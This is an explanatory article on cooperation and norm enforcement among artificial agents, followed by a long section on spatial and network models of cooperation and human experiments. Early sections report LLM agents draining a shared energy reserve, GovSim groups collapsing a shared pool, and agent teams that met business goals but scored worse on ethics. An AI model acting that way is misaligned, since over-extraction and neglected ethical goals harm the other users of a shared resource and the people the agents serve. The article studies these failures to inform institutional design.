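# Institutions and norm enforcement among artificial agents, and the lessons of spatial cooperation models

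## Social dilemmas, norms and institutions

When artificial agents share a resource or trade with one another, each can gain by relying on the others to cooperate while not cooperating itself. Human groups deal with the same problem through customs, penalties, courts and other means. Research on norm enforcement among artificial agents examines which of these also work for software. Some of these agents are little more than points on a grid that copy their neighbours. Others are LLM agents, in which a large language model (a program trained on large amounts of text, such as the one behind ChatGPT) chooses what to do.

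GitHub, a website where programmers store software and work on it together, already serves agents that belong to a great many owners. In *An update on GitHub availability* (April 2026), GitHub named the rapid spread of coding agents as the main reason why its load had outrun its plans. In October 2025 the company had set out to increase capacity tenfold; by February 2026 it was designing for thirtyfold. A developer who runs ten agents instead of one gets more done, while the strain on the platform falls on everybody who uses it. GitHub's answer so far has mostly been to build more and to waste less. (The two recent failures that the post describes had other causes, a software fault and probably a botnet attack.)

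*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) simulated four LLM agents that each managed the electricity of one "prosumer", a customer with a surplus by day and a shortfall by night. An agent could store energy privately, give some to a shared reserve, cut its own demand or draw on the reserve. The researchers told each agent to keep its own supply going and said nothing about preserving the reserve, which regrew at a rate that depended on how full it was. The agents could not talk to one another or see what the others had taken. The reserve held up as long as the agents' combined needs stayed within what it could replace. When needs exceeded its maximum regrowth by a fifth, the agents took five to seven rounds to drain it below the level at which it regrew fastest, and so had less electricity later. This happened with GPT, Gemini and Grok models, though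 each run used four copies of a single model.

A single owner can do little about this. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, points out that a company whose agents limit their use of a shared resource soon loses out to companies whose agents do not.

For the energy experiment, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also calculated what purely self-interested users would do if they valued each round at 95% of the one before. Such users would have kept the reserve going, but the LLM agents behaved like much more impatient ones. Their failure therefore looks more like short-sightedness than a clever pursuit of private gain, and the two may need different remedies. A fine changes what an agent stands to gain, but a warning may be more useful to an agent that doesn't look ahead.

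### Two games

Theorists study the conflict between private and common gain in simple games. In the donation game, two players each decide whether to pay a cost *c* so that the other receives a larger benefit *b*. Suppose *c* is 1 and *b* is 3. If both pay, each gains 2, and if neither pays, each gets nothing. If only one pays, that player loses 1 and the other gains 3. Refusing to pay therefore earns a player 3 instead of 2 if the partner pays, and 0 instead of −1 if the partner refuses. Each player does better by refusing ("defecting") whatever the partner does, although both would prefer mutual payment ("cooperation") to mutual refusal. The donation game is a simple form of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the most famous social dilemma.

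The public goods game extends this to groups. Each of *n* agents starts with an endowment *e* and puts some part of it, *g*, into a common pool. The pool is multiplied by a factor *r* and divided equally among all members, whether or not they contributed. Agent *i* ends up with

payoff of *i* = *e* − *gᵢ* + *r*(*g₁* + … + *gₙ*)/*n*

Suppose five agents have 10 tokens each, the factor is 3, and each agent contributes everything or nothing.

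| Other agents who contribute | Payoff from contributing | Payoff from keeping the tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 10 |
| 1 | 12 | 16 |
| 2 | 18 | 22 |
| 3 | 24 | 28 |
| 4 | 30 | 34 |

In every row, an agent earns 4 more tokens by keeping its tokens, because each contributed token becomes three and the contributor gets back only a fifth of that, or 0.6 of a token. Contributing is a loss for the contributor when *r* is smaller than *n* and a gain for the group when *r* is larger than 1, so the game is a dilemma when *r* is between 1 and *n*. If all five agents follow their best reply, each finishes with 10 tokens, but each would have 30 if they all contributed. An agent that keeps its tokens and still collects its share of the pool is a free-rider.

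A shared fishery or energy reserve has much the same structure in reverse, because agents contribute by taking less than they could. The added difficulty is that what they leave today determines what regrows for tomorrow.

Real players don't always follow the best reply. People in laboratory versions of the game usually contribute something at first and less in later rounds, while recent language models often defect in dilemmas they face only once.

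### Where the question comes from

In the early 1980s the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran tournaments in which computer programs repeatedly played the Prisoner's Dilemma against each other. The winner was "tit for tat", which cooperates at first and then repeats its partner's last move. Because the game was repeated, programs could respond to defection in later rounds. But this works best between two players. In a group of five, an agent that stops contributing in protest hurts the other contributors as much as it hurts the free-rider. Groups need a way to direct the response at the free-rider alone, and in 1986 Axelrod studied that problem with a simulation in which players could give up some of their own points to punish defectors.

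In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that a pasture open to all will be overgrazed, the "tragedy of the commons". Elinor Ostrom's 1990 book drew on fieldwork to describe fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems that their users had kept going, often for generations. From these cases she derived a set of design principles, including monitoring and penalties that start small. In artificial intelligence research, Turner argued as early as 1993 that artificial agents sharing a limited resource could reproduce the structure of the commons, as Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues recount.

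The current research programme owes much to *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), which proposed that the field should work on cooperation as a goal in its own right. The paper listed institutions among the requirements for cooperation, along with understanding, communication and the ability to make binding commitments.

### Conventions, norms, sanctions and institutions

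Everyday speech runs these words together. Dafoe and colleagues separate them, roughly, by what holds a pattern of behaviour in place.

A convention is a shared way of acting that each agent wants to follow as long as the others do. Driving on the left in Britain is a convention because each driver is safer keeping left when everyone else does, even without the threat of a fine. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) cites evidence that populations of interacting agents develop conventions spontaneously, along with strong collective biases that the individual agents did not have.

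Things are different when an agent would gain by deviating. On a file-sharing network, each user does best by downloading files and offering none. Dafoe and colleagues describe how users may begin to refuse files to anyone who doesn't share. "If you download, share" then becomes a norm, a standard whose violation others are disposed to penalise. Each refusal is a sanction, a penalty or reward that an agent receives because of what it did. Later the network's makers may write the rule into its software, which then slows downloads for users who supply little. The network now has an institution, which is a lasting set of rules, roles and resources that determines who may do what, who judges violations and who applies the sanctions.

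Reid and colleagues suggest an automatic brake that slows or pauses all agents when their total use of a resource passes some threshold. The brake is part of an institution, but it isn't a sanction, because it affects light and heavy users alike.

Dafoe and colleagues also use "institution" in a wide sense that includes norms. The narrow sense is more useful for asking who pays for enforcement. In the five-agent game, free-riding gains an agent 4 tokens, so a fine of 5 makes contributing the better choice. But if imposing the fine costs anything, an agent can contribute its 10 tokens and leave the punishing to others, which makes it a second-order free-rider. An institution can settle in advance who imposes fines and how that work is funded, which a norm by itself does not do.

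In practice the two often support each other. *Cooperative Infrastructure*, a unit of an online course from the Cooperative AI Foundation, gives the example of a central identity system for agents. A government might run it, and agents could use it to avoid partners with a history of bad behaviour, without a central authority imposing penalties.

### How agents change their behaviour

Whether a fine works also depends on the mechanism by which agents change their behavior, and studies in this field use three that have little in common.

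In evolutionary models, an agent carries a strategy such as "always contribute" and does no reasoning. From time to time it compares its payoff with another agent's and tends to copy the strategy that earned more. The model's update rule specifies exactly how this happens. In the game above, a free-rider among four contributors earns 34, while each contributor earns 24. Contributors who make this comparison tend to switch, and payoffs fall towards 10 each. A fine affects such a population only by lowering the payoff that others compare with their own.

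A reinforcement learning agent doesn't need to see what others earn, because it learns to repeat the actions that brought it reward. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, gave a simple version of this ability to groups of seven agents built on small language models. Each agent repeatedly decided whether to use a resource with limited capacity. Johnson's examples are devices such as hospital monitors and infusion pumps from different manufacturers sharing one wireless channel. If demand fit the capacity, users scored a point and agents that held back lost one. If demand was too high, the scores were reversed. When the resource had room for more than about half of the agents, learning in a mixed group of models brought overload close to zero. When it had less room, learning agents overloaded it more often than agents that tossed a weighted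 coin. The experiment shows that agents can each learn from their own rewards and leave the group worse off, but the models were tiny by current standards, and the task was a crowding game rather than a social dilemma, since the best choice is whatever the majority avoids.

LLM agents, by contrast, mostly change because the text they read changes from round to round, while the model itself stays fixed. GovSim, for example, is a test in which agents harvest from a shared pool. In the version that *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes, the pool holds up to 100 units, whatever the agents leave doubles before the next round, and the pool collapses if it falls below 5. Five agents can take 10 units each from a full pool in every round, but if they take 20 each, they destroy it at once. Before choosing, each agent reads the current level of the pool and everything that every agent has harvested so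 far, so it can work out who has been greedy and reason about what will happen next. Even so, most groups in the original GovSim study of 2024 failed to preserve the resource, as Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues note.

An LLM agent may respond to a fine as soon as it reads about it, before anyone has paid. It may also respond to things that would not affect an agent that copies its neighbours according to their payoffs. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite findings that LLM agents play the same game differently when only the wording of the situation changes. A result for agents that copy their neighbours is therefore a hypothesis about LLM agents and needs to be tested on them.

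### Aligned agents and bad collective outcomes

Several works from 2026 argue that aligning each model, that is, training it to act in accordance with human intentions or values, does not make the problem go away. Truong, Huang and colleagues make this case in *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a position paper for a 2026 workshop at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. They describe codebases, databases and computing power as "artificial commons", in which free-riding and over-extraction can reappear even if every agent would pass a safety test on its own. *Institutional AI* (2026) likewise argues that alignment research should study the whole system of interacting agents.

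The evidence that individually aligned agents can behave unethically as a group is suggestive but incomplete. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, reviews several experiments. In one, Shen and colleagues used models trained to follow written principles set by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Teams of agents met business goals better than single agents did but scored worse on ethics. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes how this can happen in software projects when the team splits the job into parts, each agent works on its own part, and no agent keeps track of the ethical goal for the whole. But as Großmann concedes, none of the studies establishes that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with, so a sceptic can attribute the results to flaws in the individual agents.

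The sceptic could say the same of the energy experiment, where one more line of instructions about the reserve might have helped. A company that owns all the agents could easily try this, but it is much less promising where the agents have different owners. An agent that faithfully serves its own owner keeps its 10 tokens, so better alignment with the owner can leave the dilemma unchanged. Aligning every agent with the interests of everyone affected would remove the dilemma, but no single owner can do this, and each has a reason to wait for the others to do it first.

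Truong and colleagues therefore propose to test the "model-in-institution", which means testing the same models under different rules, resources, group compositions and methods of enforcement. They concentrate on sanctions because sanctions give rules consequences, but they do not ask for more punishment. Penalties can consume resources or set off further penalties, and a group may fail to repair the damage afterwards. They want to test sanctions together with the functions that make a penalty intelligible to the agent that receives it, keep it proportionate, make it legitimate and allow someone to reverse it.

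## How spatial structure sustains cooperation

Cooperation can survive without sanctions, memory or reputation if agents interact only with a few neighbours. Martin Nowak and Robert May showed this in 1992 with a simple computer model, and much of the later theory of cooperation on networks builds on it.

In a well-mixed population, where every agent is equally likely to meet every other, cooperators and defectors face the same mix of partners. Defectors receive the same help but give none, so they always get higher payoffs, and if agents copy those who do better, the population ends up defecting. When agents interact locally, cooperators may mostly meet other cooperators, and the benefits they receive from one another can outweigh what they give up by cooperating. Nowak (2006), in *Spatial Games*, calls this "spatial reciprocity".

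### Agents on a grid

Each cell of a square grid holds one agent, which either always cooperates or always defects. In every round, each agent plays a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma with the agents in the eight cells around it and adds up its payoffs. It then adopts the strategy of whichever agent scored highest among itself and those eight neighbours. All agents update at the same time, and nothing is random after the starting arrangement.

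Two cooperators who meet get 1 point each. A defector who meets a cooperator gets *T*, the "temptation", which is larger than 1, and the cooperator gets nothing. Two defectors also get nothing. The game is slightly milder than the donation game, because a cooperator who meets a defector does no worse than another defector would. Its advantage is that only *T* varies.

A lone cooperator scores 0 while each of its neighbours scores *T*, so it defects from the next round on. Cooperators who start next to one another can do much better.

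### One cluster worked by hand

Take a block of three by three cooperators with defectors everywhere else.

| Agent | Cooperating neighbours | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator in the centre | 8 | 8 |
| Cooperator in the middle of a side | 5 | 5 |
| Cooperator at a corner | 3 | 3 |
| Defector facing the middle of a side | 3 | 3*T* |
| Defector facing the end of a side | 2 | 2*T* |
| Defector diagonally off a corner | 1 | *T* |

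When *T* is 1.6, the defector facing the middle of a side earns 4.8, more than any other defector, but it borders a cooperator that earns 5, so it switches. The defectors facing the ends of the side border the same cooperator and switch too. The defector diagonally off the corner touches only one cooperator, which earns 3, and two defectors that earn 3.2, so it keeps defecting. The block gains three cooperators on each side and grows from 9 to 21.

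If *T* is 1.7, the defector facing the middle of a side earns 5.1 and no longer has a reason to switch. The block stops growing but doesn't shrink, because every cooperator on its rim touches the one in the centre and keeps copying it. The central cooperator has no defecting neighbours and earns 8. This lasts until 3*T* exceeds 8, at a temptation of about 2.67. *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (Perc, Jordan and colleagues, 2017) likewise traces the effect to the protected interior of compact clusters.

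Defectors, by contrast, reduce their own payoffs as they spread, because they convert the cooperators they exploit. A single defector among cooperators earns 8*T* and converts all eight neighbours in one round. It is then surrounded by defectors and earns nothing. In the resulting block of nine, the corner defectors earn the most, at 5*T*, but cooperators in the row beyond those bordering the block earn 8. The block can therefore expand only if *T* is above 1.6.

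For temptations between 8/5 and 5/3, clusters of cooperators and clusters of defectors can both grow. Cooperators advance along straight edges and defectors advance at corners, so clusters keep expanding, colliding and breaking up. Nowak found that the share of cooperators still stays close to 30% from most starting arrangements. Cooperators dominate the grid below this range, and only a few unchanging clusters of them remain above it.

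The 1992 model differed only in that each agent also played against itself, according to *Spatial chaos in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, a textbook chapter that rebuilds the model. Self-play gives every cooperator an extra point and moves the turbulent range to temptations between 1.8 and 2. At a temptation of 1.85, the share of cooperators fluctuated around 31.8%.

### What survives when temptation is high

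Nowak and May's agents respond to any difference in payoff, however small, which theorists call strong selection. Hardly any cooperation remains under such conditions, even though a block of cooperators can survive a temptation of 2.6.

Segovia-Martin (2026), in *Topological Traps in Evolutionary Games*, simulated the grid without self-play, with 10,000 agents, about half of whom cooperated at the start. He ran 1,000 simulations at each temptation value and recorded the shapes of the cooperating clusters after about 100 rounds. On average, 43% of agents cooperated at a temptation of 1.60, 21% at 1.65, and 0.02% at 1.67, just past 5/3. The last figure is about two agents per run, equivalent to one block of nine in every four runs.

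Above a temptation of 5/3, the only stable clusters were completely filled rectangles at least three cells wide. These remained as safe as the arithmetic above implies, but fewer new ones formed, because the irregular clusters that could grow and merge into large areas of cooperation at lower temptations now disappeared. Even a full rectangle is at risk in the first few rounds, when stray cooperators nearby can raise the payoffs of defectors at its edge. At a temptation of 1.7, a defector that touches three members of the rectangle and two strays earns 8.5, more than the cooperator at the rectangle's centre.

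Segovia-Martin also ran the game on a network in which each agent still had eight neighbours, but drawn at random from the whole population. An agent's neighbours are then rarely neighbours of each other, so compact blocks cannot form. Cooperation declined at much lower temptations, from about 92% at 1.10 to 19% at 1.45 and roughly 0.1% from 1.55 onwards. Most of the surviving clusters were stars, in which one cooperator, the hub, has eight cooperating neighbours who have no other cooperating neighbours. These outer agents earn only 1 point, less than the defectors next to them, but they keep copying the hub, which earns 8.

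On both networks, the typical surviving cluster contains an agent whose neighbours all cooperate. Random starting strategies seldom produce a lasting cluster. Complete blocks of cooperators placed on the grid would persist throughout the range of temptations that Segovia-Martin tested, provided stray cooperators were kept away from them. The near-zero averages therefore reflect how rarely such clusters form by chance, rather than an inability to survive once formed.

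### Deriving the rule *b*/*c* > *k*

Grid calculations of this kind have to be redone for each network. Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, found a general condition by going to the opposite extreme. They assumed weak selection, in which the game has only a small influence on whom agents copy. Cooperation then has an advantage if the benefit-to-cost ratio exceeds the number of neighbours:

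*b*/*c* > *k*

The agents play the donation game on a network in which everyone has *k* neighbours. For each neighbour, a cooperator loses *c* and the neighbour gains *b*. At every step, one randomly chosen agent dies and its neighbours compete for the vacant site, where a higher payoff slightly improves a neighbour's chances. In a social setting, this "death-birth" updating can represent an agent that gives up its strategy and copies a neighbour, with a slight preference for those with higher payoffs.

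Suppose a defector's site falls vacant, and compare two of its neighbours, a cooperator and a defector. Each has *k* − 1 other neighbours. Let *q*(C|C) be the probability that a neighbour of a cooperator cooperates, and *q*(C|D) the probability that a neighbour of a defector does. Their expected payoffs are

cooperator: *b*(*k* − 1)*q*(C|C) − *kc*

defector: *b*(*k* − 1)*q*(C|D)

The cooperator pays for all *k* neighbours, including the one whose site is now vacant. (Had a cooperator occupied that site, both rivals would have received an extra *b* from it, and the comparison would come out the same.)

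To find how far the two probabilities differ, Ohtsuki and colleagues used pair approximation, which tracks neighbouring pairs of agents and estimates the frequency of every larger pattern from them. Under weak selection, copying is almost random, and the local arrangement of strategies settles long before the overall share of cooperators changes much. Counting the pairs of neighbouring cooperators shows where this arrangement settles.

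When a cooperator's strategy takes over a defector's site, the new cooperator has at least one cooperating neighbour, namely the agent it copied. Among its other neighbours it has (*k* − 1)*q*(C|D) cooperators on average. The change therefore creates 1 + (*k* − 1)*q*(C|D) new pairs. When a defector's strategy takes over a cooperator's site, the copied neighbour is a defector, and the number of pairs lost is (*k* − 1)*q*(C|C) on average. With nearly random copying, the two kinds of takeover are equally frequent. Gains and losses balance when

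1 + (*k* − 1)*q*(C|D) = (*k* − 1)*q*(C|C)

so the two probabilities differ by 1/(*k* − 1). Put differently, the cooperator has on average one more cooperating neighbour than the defector has, because strategies spread to adjacent sites. That one neighbour is worth *b*. Subtracting the defector's payoff from the cooperator's leaves *b* − *kc*, which is positive when *b*/*c* is larger than *k*.

Take a benefit of 6, a cost of 1 and a population in which half of the agents cooperate.

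| | 4 neighbours | 8 neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| The cooperator's other cooperating neighbours | 2 | 4 |
| The defector's other cooperating neighbours | 1 | 3 |
| The cooperator's payoff | 12 − 4 = 8 | 24 − 8 = 16 |
| The defector's payoff | 6 | 18 |
| Difference, *b* − *kc* | 2 | −2 |

Selection favours cooperation when each agent has four neighbours but opposes it when each has eight. Extra neighbours add to a cooperator's costs, yet it still has on average only one more cooperating neighbour than a defector does. Ohtsuki and colleagues point out the resemblance to Hamilton's rule in biology, by which selection can favour helping a relative if the benefit-to-cost ratio *b*/*c* exceeds 1/*r*, where *r* is the degree of relatedness. Having fewer neighbours therefore has a similar effect to being more closely related to them.

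In this theory, selection "favours" cooperation if it gives a single cooperator's strategy more than a 1/*N* chance of eventually taking over a population of *N* agents. The chance would be 1/*N* if the game had no influence. In a population of 100, selection might raise it from 1% to a little over 1%, so even a favoured cooperator usually disappears.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The derivation requires weak selection and a population much larger than *k*. It also requires that all agents have the same number of neighbours and that no two neighbours of an agent are neighbours of each other. Ohtsuki and colleagues checked the rule with simulations of 100 and 500 agents on several kinds of network, including some that break the last two conditions. The rule was a good approximation, though a ratio just above *k* was not always enough to favour cooperation. The difference between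 *k* and the ratio needed was largest on networks where agents had many neighbours and differed in how many.

Changing the update rule harms cooperation more. Under what Ohtsuki and colleagues call imitation updating, the chosen agent may also keep its own strategy, and is more likely to do so when it earns more. The condition for favouring cooperation becomes *b*/*c* > *k* + 2. With four neighbours and a *b*/*c* ratio of 6, cooperation is exactly at the threshold and has no advantage.

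Under "birth-death" updating, selection never favours cooperation. The model first picks an agent to reproduce, favouring higher earners, and that agent's strategy then replaces a random neighbour's. A cooperator now competes directly with the defector next to it. Not counting each other, the cooperator has one more cooperating neighbour than the defector, but the defector also has the cooperator as a neighbour. Both therefore receive the same benefits, but only the cooperator pays the cost of cooperating. Chen, McAvoy and Nowak (2016), in *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs*, extended this result to every starting arrangement of cooperators and defectors.

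The order of two steps in a computer program thus determines whether a sparse network helps at all. The strength of selection matters too. With eight neighbours and a *b*/*c* ratio of 6, the weak-selection rule gives cooperation no advantage. With the same payoffs, however, cooperation can spread in the grid model, where agents copy their best-scoring neighbour. In a three-by-three block of cooperators, the one in the middle of a side earns 5 × 6 − 8 = 22, while the defector facing it earns 3 × 6 = 18, so the defector switches and the block grows. Along a straight edge, cooperators advance whenever *b*/*c* exceeds 4, half the threshold of 8 under the weak-selection rule.

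### Networks of any shape

Real networks have triangles, strong and weak ties, and members with very different numbers of contacts. In *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure*, Allen, Lippner and colleagues (2016) derived an exact condition for cooperation that covers all such networks, again under weak selection. They used coalescent theory, which traces strategies backwards in time. An agent copied its strategy from a neighbour, who copied it from another neighbour, so the line of descent is a random walk through the network. When the walks from two agents meet, they have reached a common ancestor. The longer the walks take to meet on average, the less similar the two agents' strategies tend to be.

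Let *t*₁, *t*₂ and *t*₃ be the average meeting times for agents at the two ends of a random walk of one, two and three steps. With death-birth updating, selection favours cooperation if *b*/*c* exceeds

(*b*/*c*)\* = *t*₂ / (*t*₃ − *t*₁)

Agents that compete for the same vacant site are two steps apart, and *t*₂ reflects how much more often a cooperator bears the cost than such a rival does. The rival's neighbours are three steps from the cooperator, so *t*₃ − *t*₁ reflects how much more often the cooperator's neighbours cooperate than the rival's do. On a large network where every agent has *k* neighbours, the formula gives *k*.

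It also identifies networks on which no benefit is large enough. In a star, where every other agent is tied only to a central hub, a walk with an odd number of steps always leads from the hub to an outer agent or from an outer agent to the hub. So *t*₁ equals *t*₃, and cooperation cannot gain an advantage. Joining two large stars at their hubs lowers the threshold to 5/2. Allen and colleagues calculated thresholds for 1.3 million random networks of 100 to 150 agents, and 71% of the networks could support cooperation at some ratio of benefit to cost. More ties per agent generally made cooperation harder to support, but thresholds could differ even between networks with the same number of ties per agent.

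Cooperation does best where agents have strong ties in pairs. If each agent has eight neighbours and interacts equally with all of them, the threshold is 8. If each agent instead interacts with one partner four times as much as with each of the other seven, the formula gives a threshold of (4 + 7)²/(4² + 7), or about 5.3, so a ratio of 6 suffices. At ten times as much, the threshold is 2.7. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* (Allen, Lippner and Nowak, 2019) expresses this as an "effective degree", an agent's effective number of neighbours. An agent may therefore keep many contacts without losing the advantage of a sparse network, provided that most of its interactions and most of its copying involve a few of them. In the 2016 paper's example of Grevy's zebras, a network of every observed association behaves like a well-mixed population, while a network that emphasises preferred companions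 can promote cooperation.

### Where calculation gives way to simulation

*The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity* (Wang, Li and Szolnoki, 2026) reviews how far these methods reach. Exact results depend on weak selection, on simple models and on asking which strategy eventually takes over the whole population. On a grid of 10,000 agents with death-birth updating and a temptation of 1.7, one strategy soon took over under weak selection. When the reviewers made selection ten times stronger, cooperators and defectors continued to coexist. A formula for the chance of a complete takeover does not give the level of cooperation in such mixtures, which are much of what makes the grid models interesting.

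For selection of arbitrary strength, the computing time of known analytical methods grows exponentially with population size, except on special networks such as stars. Allen and colleagues cite a proof that no efficient general method exists unless P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Wang and colleagues add that models with more complicated mechanisms are often too hard to solve analytically.

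Large populations are hard to analyze mathematically even under weak selection, because finding all the meeting times for *N* agents involves a matrix with *N*² rows and *N*² columns. According to the review, a laptop runs out of memory at around 1,000 agents, and the largest population analyzed this way in the literature has about 5,000. The same laptop can easily simulate a grid of 160,000 agents. Simulation is therefore the normal tool for large populations under strong selection, including most models of punishment on grids, but its results hold only for the parameters tested.

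### Hubs that help and hubs that don't

Many real networks have a few hubs with far more connections than the other nodes. Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco reported in 2005 that cooperation became the dominant strategy on such "scale-free" networks across the whole range of payoffs they examined. *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties* (2006) notes that they used strong selection. Their agents also added up the payoffs from all their interactions.

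Hubs have great influence when each player's payoffs are added up across its neighbours. Under the grid game's payoffs, with a temptation of 1.5, a cooperating hub with 20 neighbours, half of whom cooperate, earns 10 points. A defecting neighbour with only two contacts earns at most 3, so it copies the hub, and the hub then earns more. A defecting hub earns 15 at first, but its score falls as its neighbours copy it and stop cooperating.

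If agents instead compare their average payoff per interaction, the cooperating hub averages 0.5 and a defector whose two contacts both cooperate averages 1.5, so the hub is no longer worth copying. Allen and colleagues used averages in their main formula and worked out a separate condition for totals. *Does the scale-free topology favor the emergence of cooperation?*, a reply to Santos and Pacheco, likewise found that the outcome depends strongly on the dynamics of the game. For software agents, it would matter whether others imitate the agent with the highest total profit or the one with the highest profit per transaction.

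### When local interaction reduces cooperation

In the snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck on opposite sides of a snowdrift. Both get home if at least one shovels, and if both shovel they share the work. Each driver would rather leave the shovelling to the other, but would rather shovel alone than stay stuck. Shovelling is cooperation and refusing is defection, so each driver does best by doing the opposite of the other. In a well-mixed population, the two strategies can coexist without any spatial structure.

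Christoph Hauert and Michael Doebeli showed in 2004 that placing the snowdrift game on a grid often reduces cooperation and can eliminate it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, compact clusters help cooperators as long as the cost of cooperating is small enough relative to the benefit, according to Hauert's online tutorial EvoLudo.

Interacting only with neighbours can make cooperation harder to sustain when shovelling takes a lot of effort. Suppose getting home adds 10 to an agent's payoff and doing the work subtracts 9.5. In a well-mixed population, a rare cooperator earns 0.5 per meeting. Defectors mostly meet other defectors and earn close to nothing, so cooperation spreads until about 10% of the population cooperates. On a grid where each agent has eight neighbours, a lone cooperator earns 8 × 0.5 = 4, while each defector around it earns 10 from it. If agents copy the highest scorer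 nearby, the cooperator switches to defection after one round, because the agents it helped are also its competitors.

The effect of local interaction depends on the game. It can protect cooperation when each agent gains by defecting whatever the others do, but it can discourage agents who would have done some of the work anyway. In either case, a cluster of cooperators gains only if the benefits stay among neighbours, which doesn't happen with a shared electricity reserve because everyone draws on it.

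## Whether spatial results hold for people and language models

Grid and network models suggest a cheap way to support cooperation among real agents, which is to give each of them a few lasting partners. The argument runs as follows:

1. In the models, local interaction can sustain cooperation.
2. It does so because agents copy neighbours who earn more.
3. People and LLM agents change their behaviour in a similar way.
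4. Local interaction can therefore sustain cooperation among people and LLM agents.

The models support the first statement for suitable games and networks. If real agents don't copy successful neighbours, the conclusion might still be true for some other reason, but the models would no longer be evidence for it.

### What copying contributes

On the grid, a three-by-three block of cooperators survives because the outer cooperators imitate the central one, which earns 8. Suppose instead that each agent chooses the best reply to its neighbours' last moves. With a temptation of 1.6, the central cooperator would have earned 8 × 1.6 = 12.8 by defecting, so it defects. The other eight do the same, and the block disappears after one round. According to the review *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation* (2021), networks in general neither support nor inhibit cooperation, and their effect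 depends on the update rule.

The results also depend on whom the agents copy. Wang, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *When groups attract*, studied public goods games in which agents belong to several overlapping groups. Within any one group, free-riders earn more than contributors, so agents that copy successful individuals tend to become free-riders. But groups with many contributors earn more than groups with few, so agents that choose a successful group and copy any of its members tend to become contributors. In five networks of political collaboration, copying from successful groups favoured cooperation once the multiplication factor reached about a tenth of the average group size. Copying successful individuals favoured it only at about 1.2 times the group size, when contributors get back more than they put in and there is no longer a dilemma.

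### People on a grid and on a network with hubs

Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012), in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, recruited 1,229 students aged 17 and 18 from 42 schools in the Spanish region of Aragón. They placed 625 of them on a grid, where everyone had four neighbours, and 604 on a network where students had between 2 and 16. In each round a student chose one move for all neighbours. Two cooperators earned 7 units each, a defector earned 10 from a cooperator, and all other payoffs were zero. In the grid game's terms, the temptation was 10/7, or about 1.43. Simulated agents that copy their neighbours cooperate widely under such conditions.

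Cooperation among the students began near 60% on both networks, quickly fell to about 40% and then drifted down to about 30%. The levels were almost the same on both networks throughout, although theorists had expected hubs to be especially helpful. Such declines are common on fixed networks. In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning* (2023), groups started at about 70% cooperation on average, and those on fixed networks ended at 43% after 15 rounds.

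The students could see what their neighbours had earned, but differences in earnings did not predict their next move. Their choices depended on how many neighbours had cooperated and what they themselves had just done. Students who had cooperated were more likely to do so again if many of their neighbours had cooperated too. Those who had defected showed no such tendency and, if anything, took advantage of cooperative neighbours. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues call this "moody" conditional cooperation. They also found some students who nearly always cooperated and others who nearly always defected.

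Under this rule, the interior of a cluster no longer protects its edge, because a cooperator there sees several defectors and may well stop cooperating, however much the cooperator behind it is earning. Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez (2015), in *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation*, observed this in an experiment where people could also move around a grid. Clusters formed but dissolved within a few rounds, as cooperators at the boundary stopped tolerating exploitation.

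*Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012), by four of the researchers behind the Aragón experiment, had predicted that experiment's outcome. Its simulated agents behaved as people had in earlier, smaller experiments, and they cooperated as much on very different networks as in a well-mixed population. A successful prediction is better evidence than a failure to find an effect, especially as the experiment ran only once on each network. *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* (Grujić, Röhl and colleagues, 2012) analysed the decisions of 400 people in 25 separate groups and also concluded that the way people update their strategies does not promote cooperation.

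People do imitate one another in a looser sense. *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* (2013) found that both cooperative and selfish behaviour spread between neighbours on relatively fixed networks. But the grid models' results depend on agents imitating successful behaviour, which is different from imitating common behaviour.

### When a fixed network did help

In *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014) arranged people in rings to play the donation game with one to three neighbours on each side. In the first experiment, 109 Yale students played 50 rounds with two neighbours and a benefit-to-cost ratio of 6. Cooperation stayed high when the students kept their positions and declined when the researchers reshuffled them every round.

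The second experiment had 1,163 online participants, who played 15 rounds with two, four or six neighbours and a benefit-to-cost ratio of 2, 4 or 6. Where the ratio exceeded the number of neighbours, cooperators formed clusters and cooperation levelled off in the second half of the game. Cooperation kept falling in the other treatments, including those where the ratio equalled the number of neighbours. It also fell at the favourable ratios when people's positions changed every round, so generous payoffs alone were not enough to sustain it.

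Most earlier experiments that found no benefit from networks had not met the *b*/*c* > *k* condition, as Rand and colleagues point out. One of them used a ratio of 3 and four neighbours. It would be convenient if the same were true of the Aragón grid, but it isn't. For games other than the donation game, the ratio has a general counterpart:

(*T* + *R* − *P* − *S*) / (*T* + *P* − *R* − *S*)

Here *T* is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, *R* for mutual cooperation, *P* for mutual defection and *S* for cooperating against a defector. In the donation game the expression reduces to *b*/*c*. With the Aragón payoffs it is 17/3, or about 5.67, well above 4.

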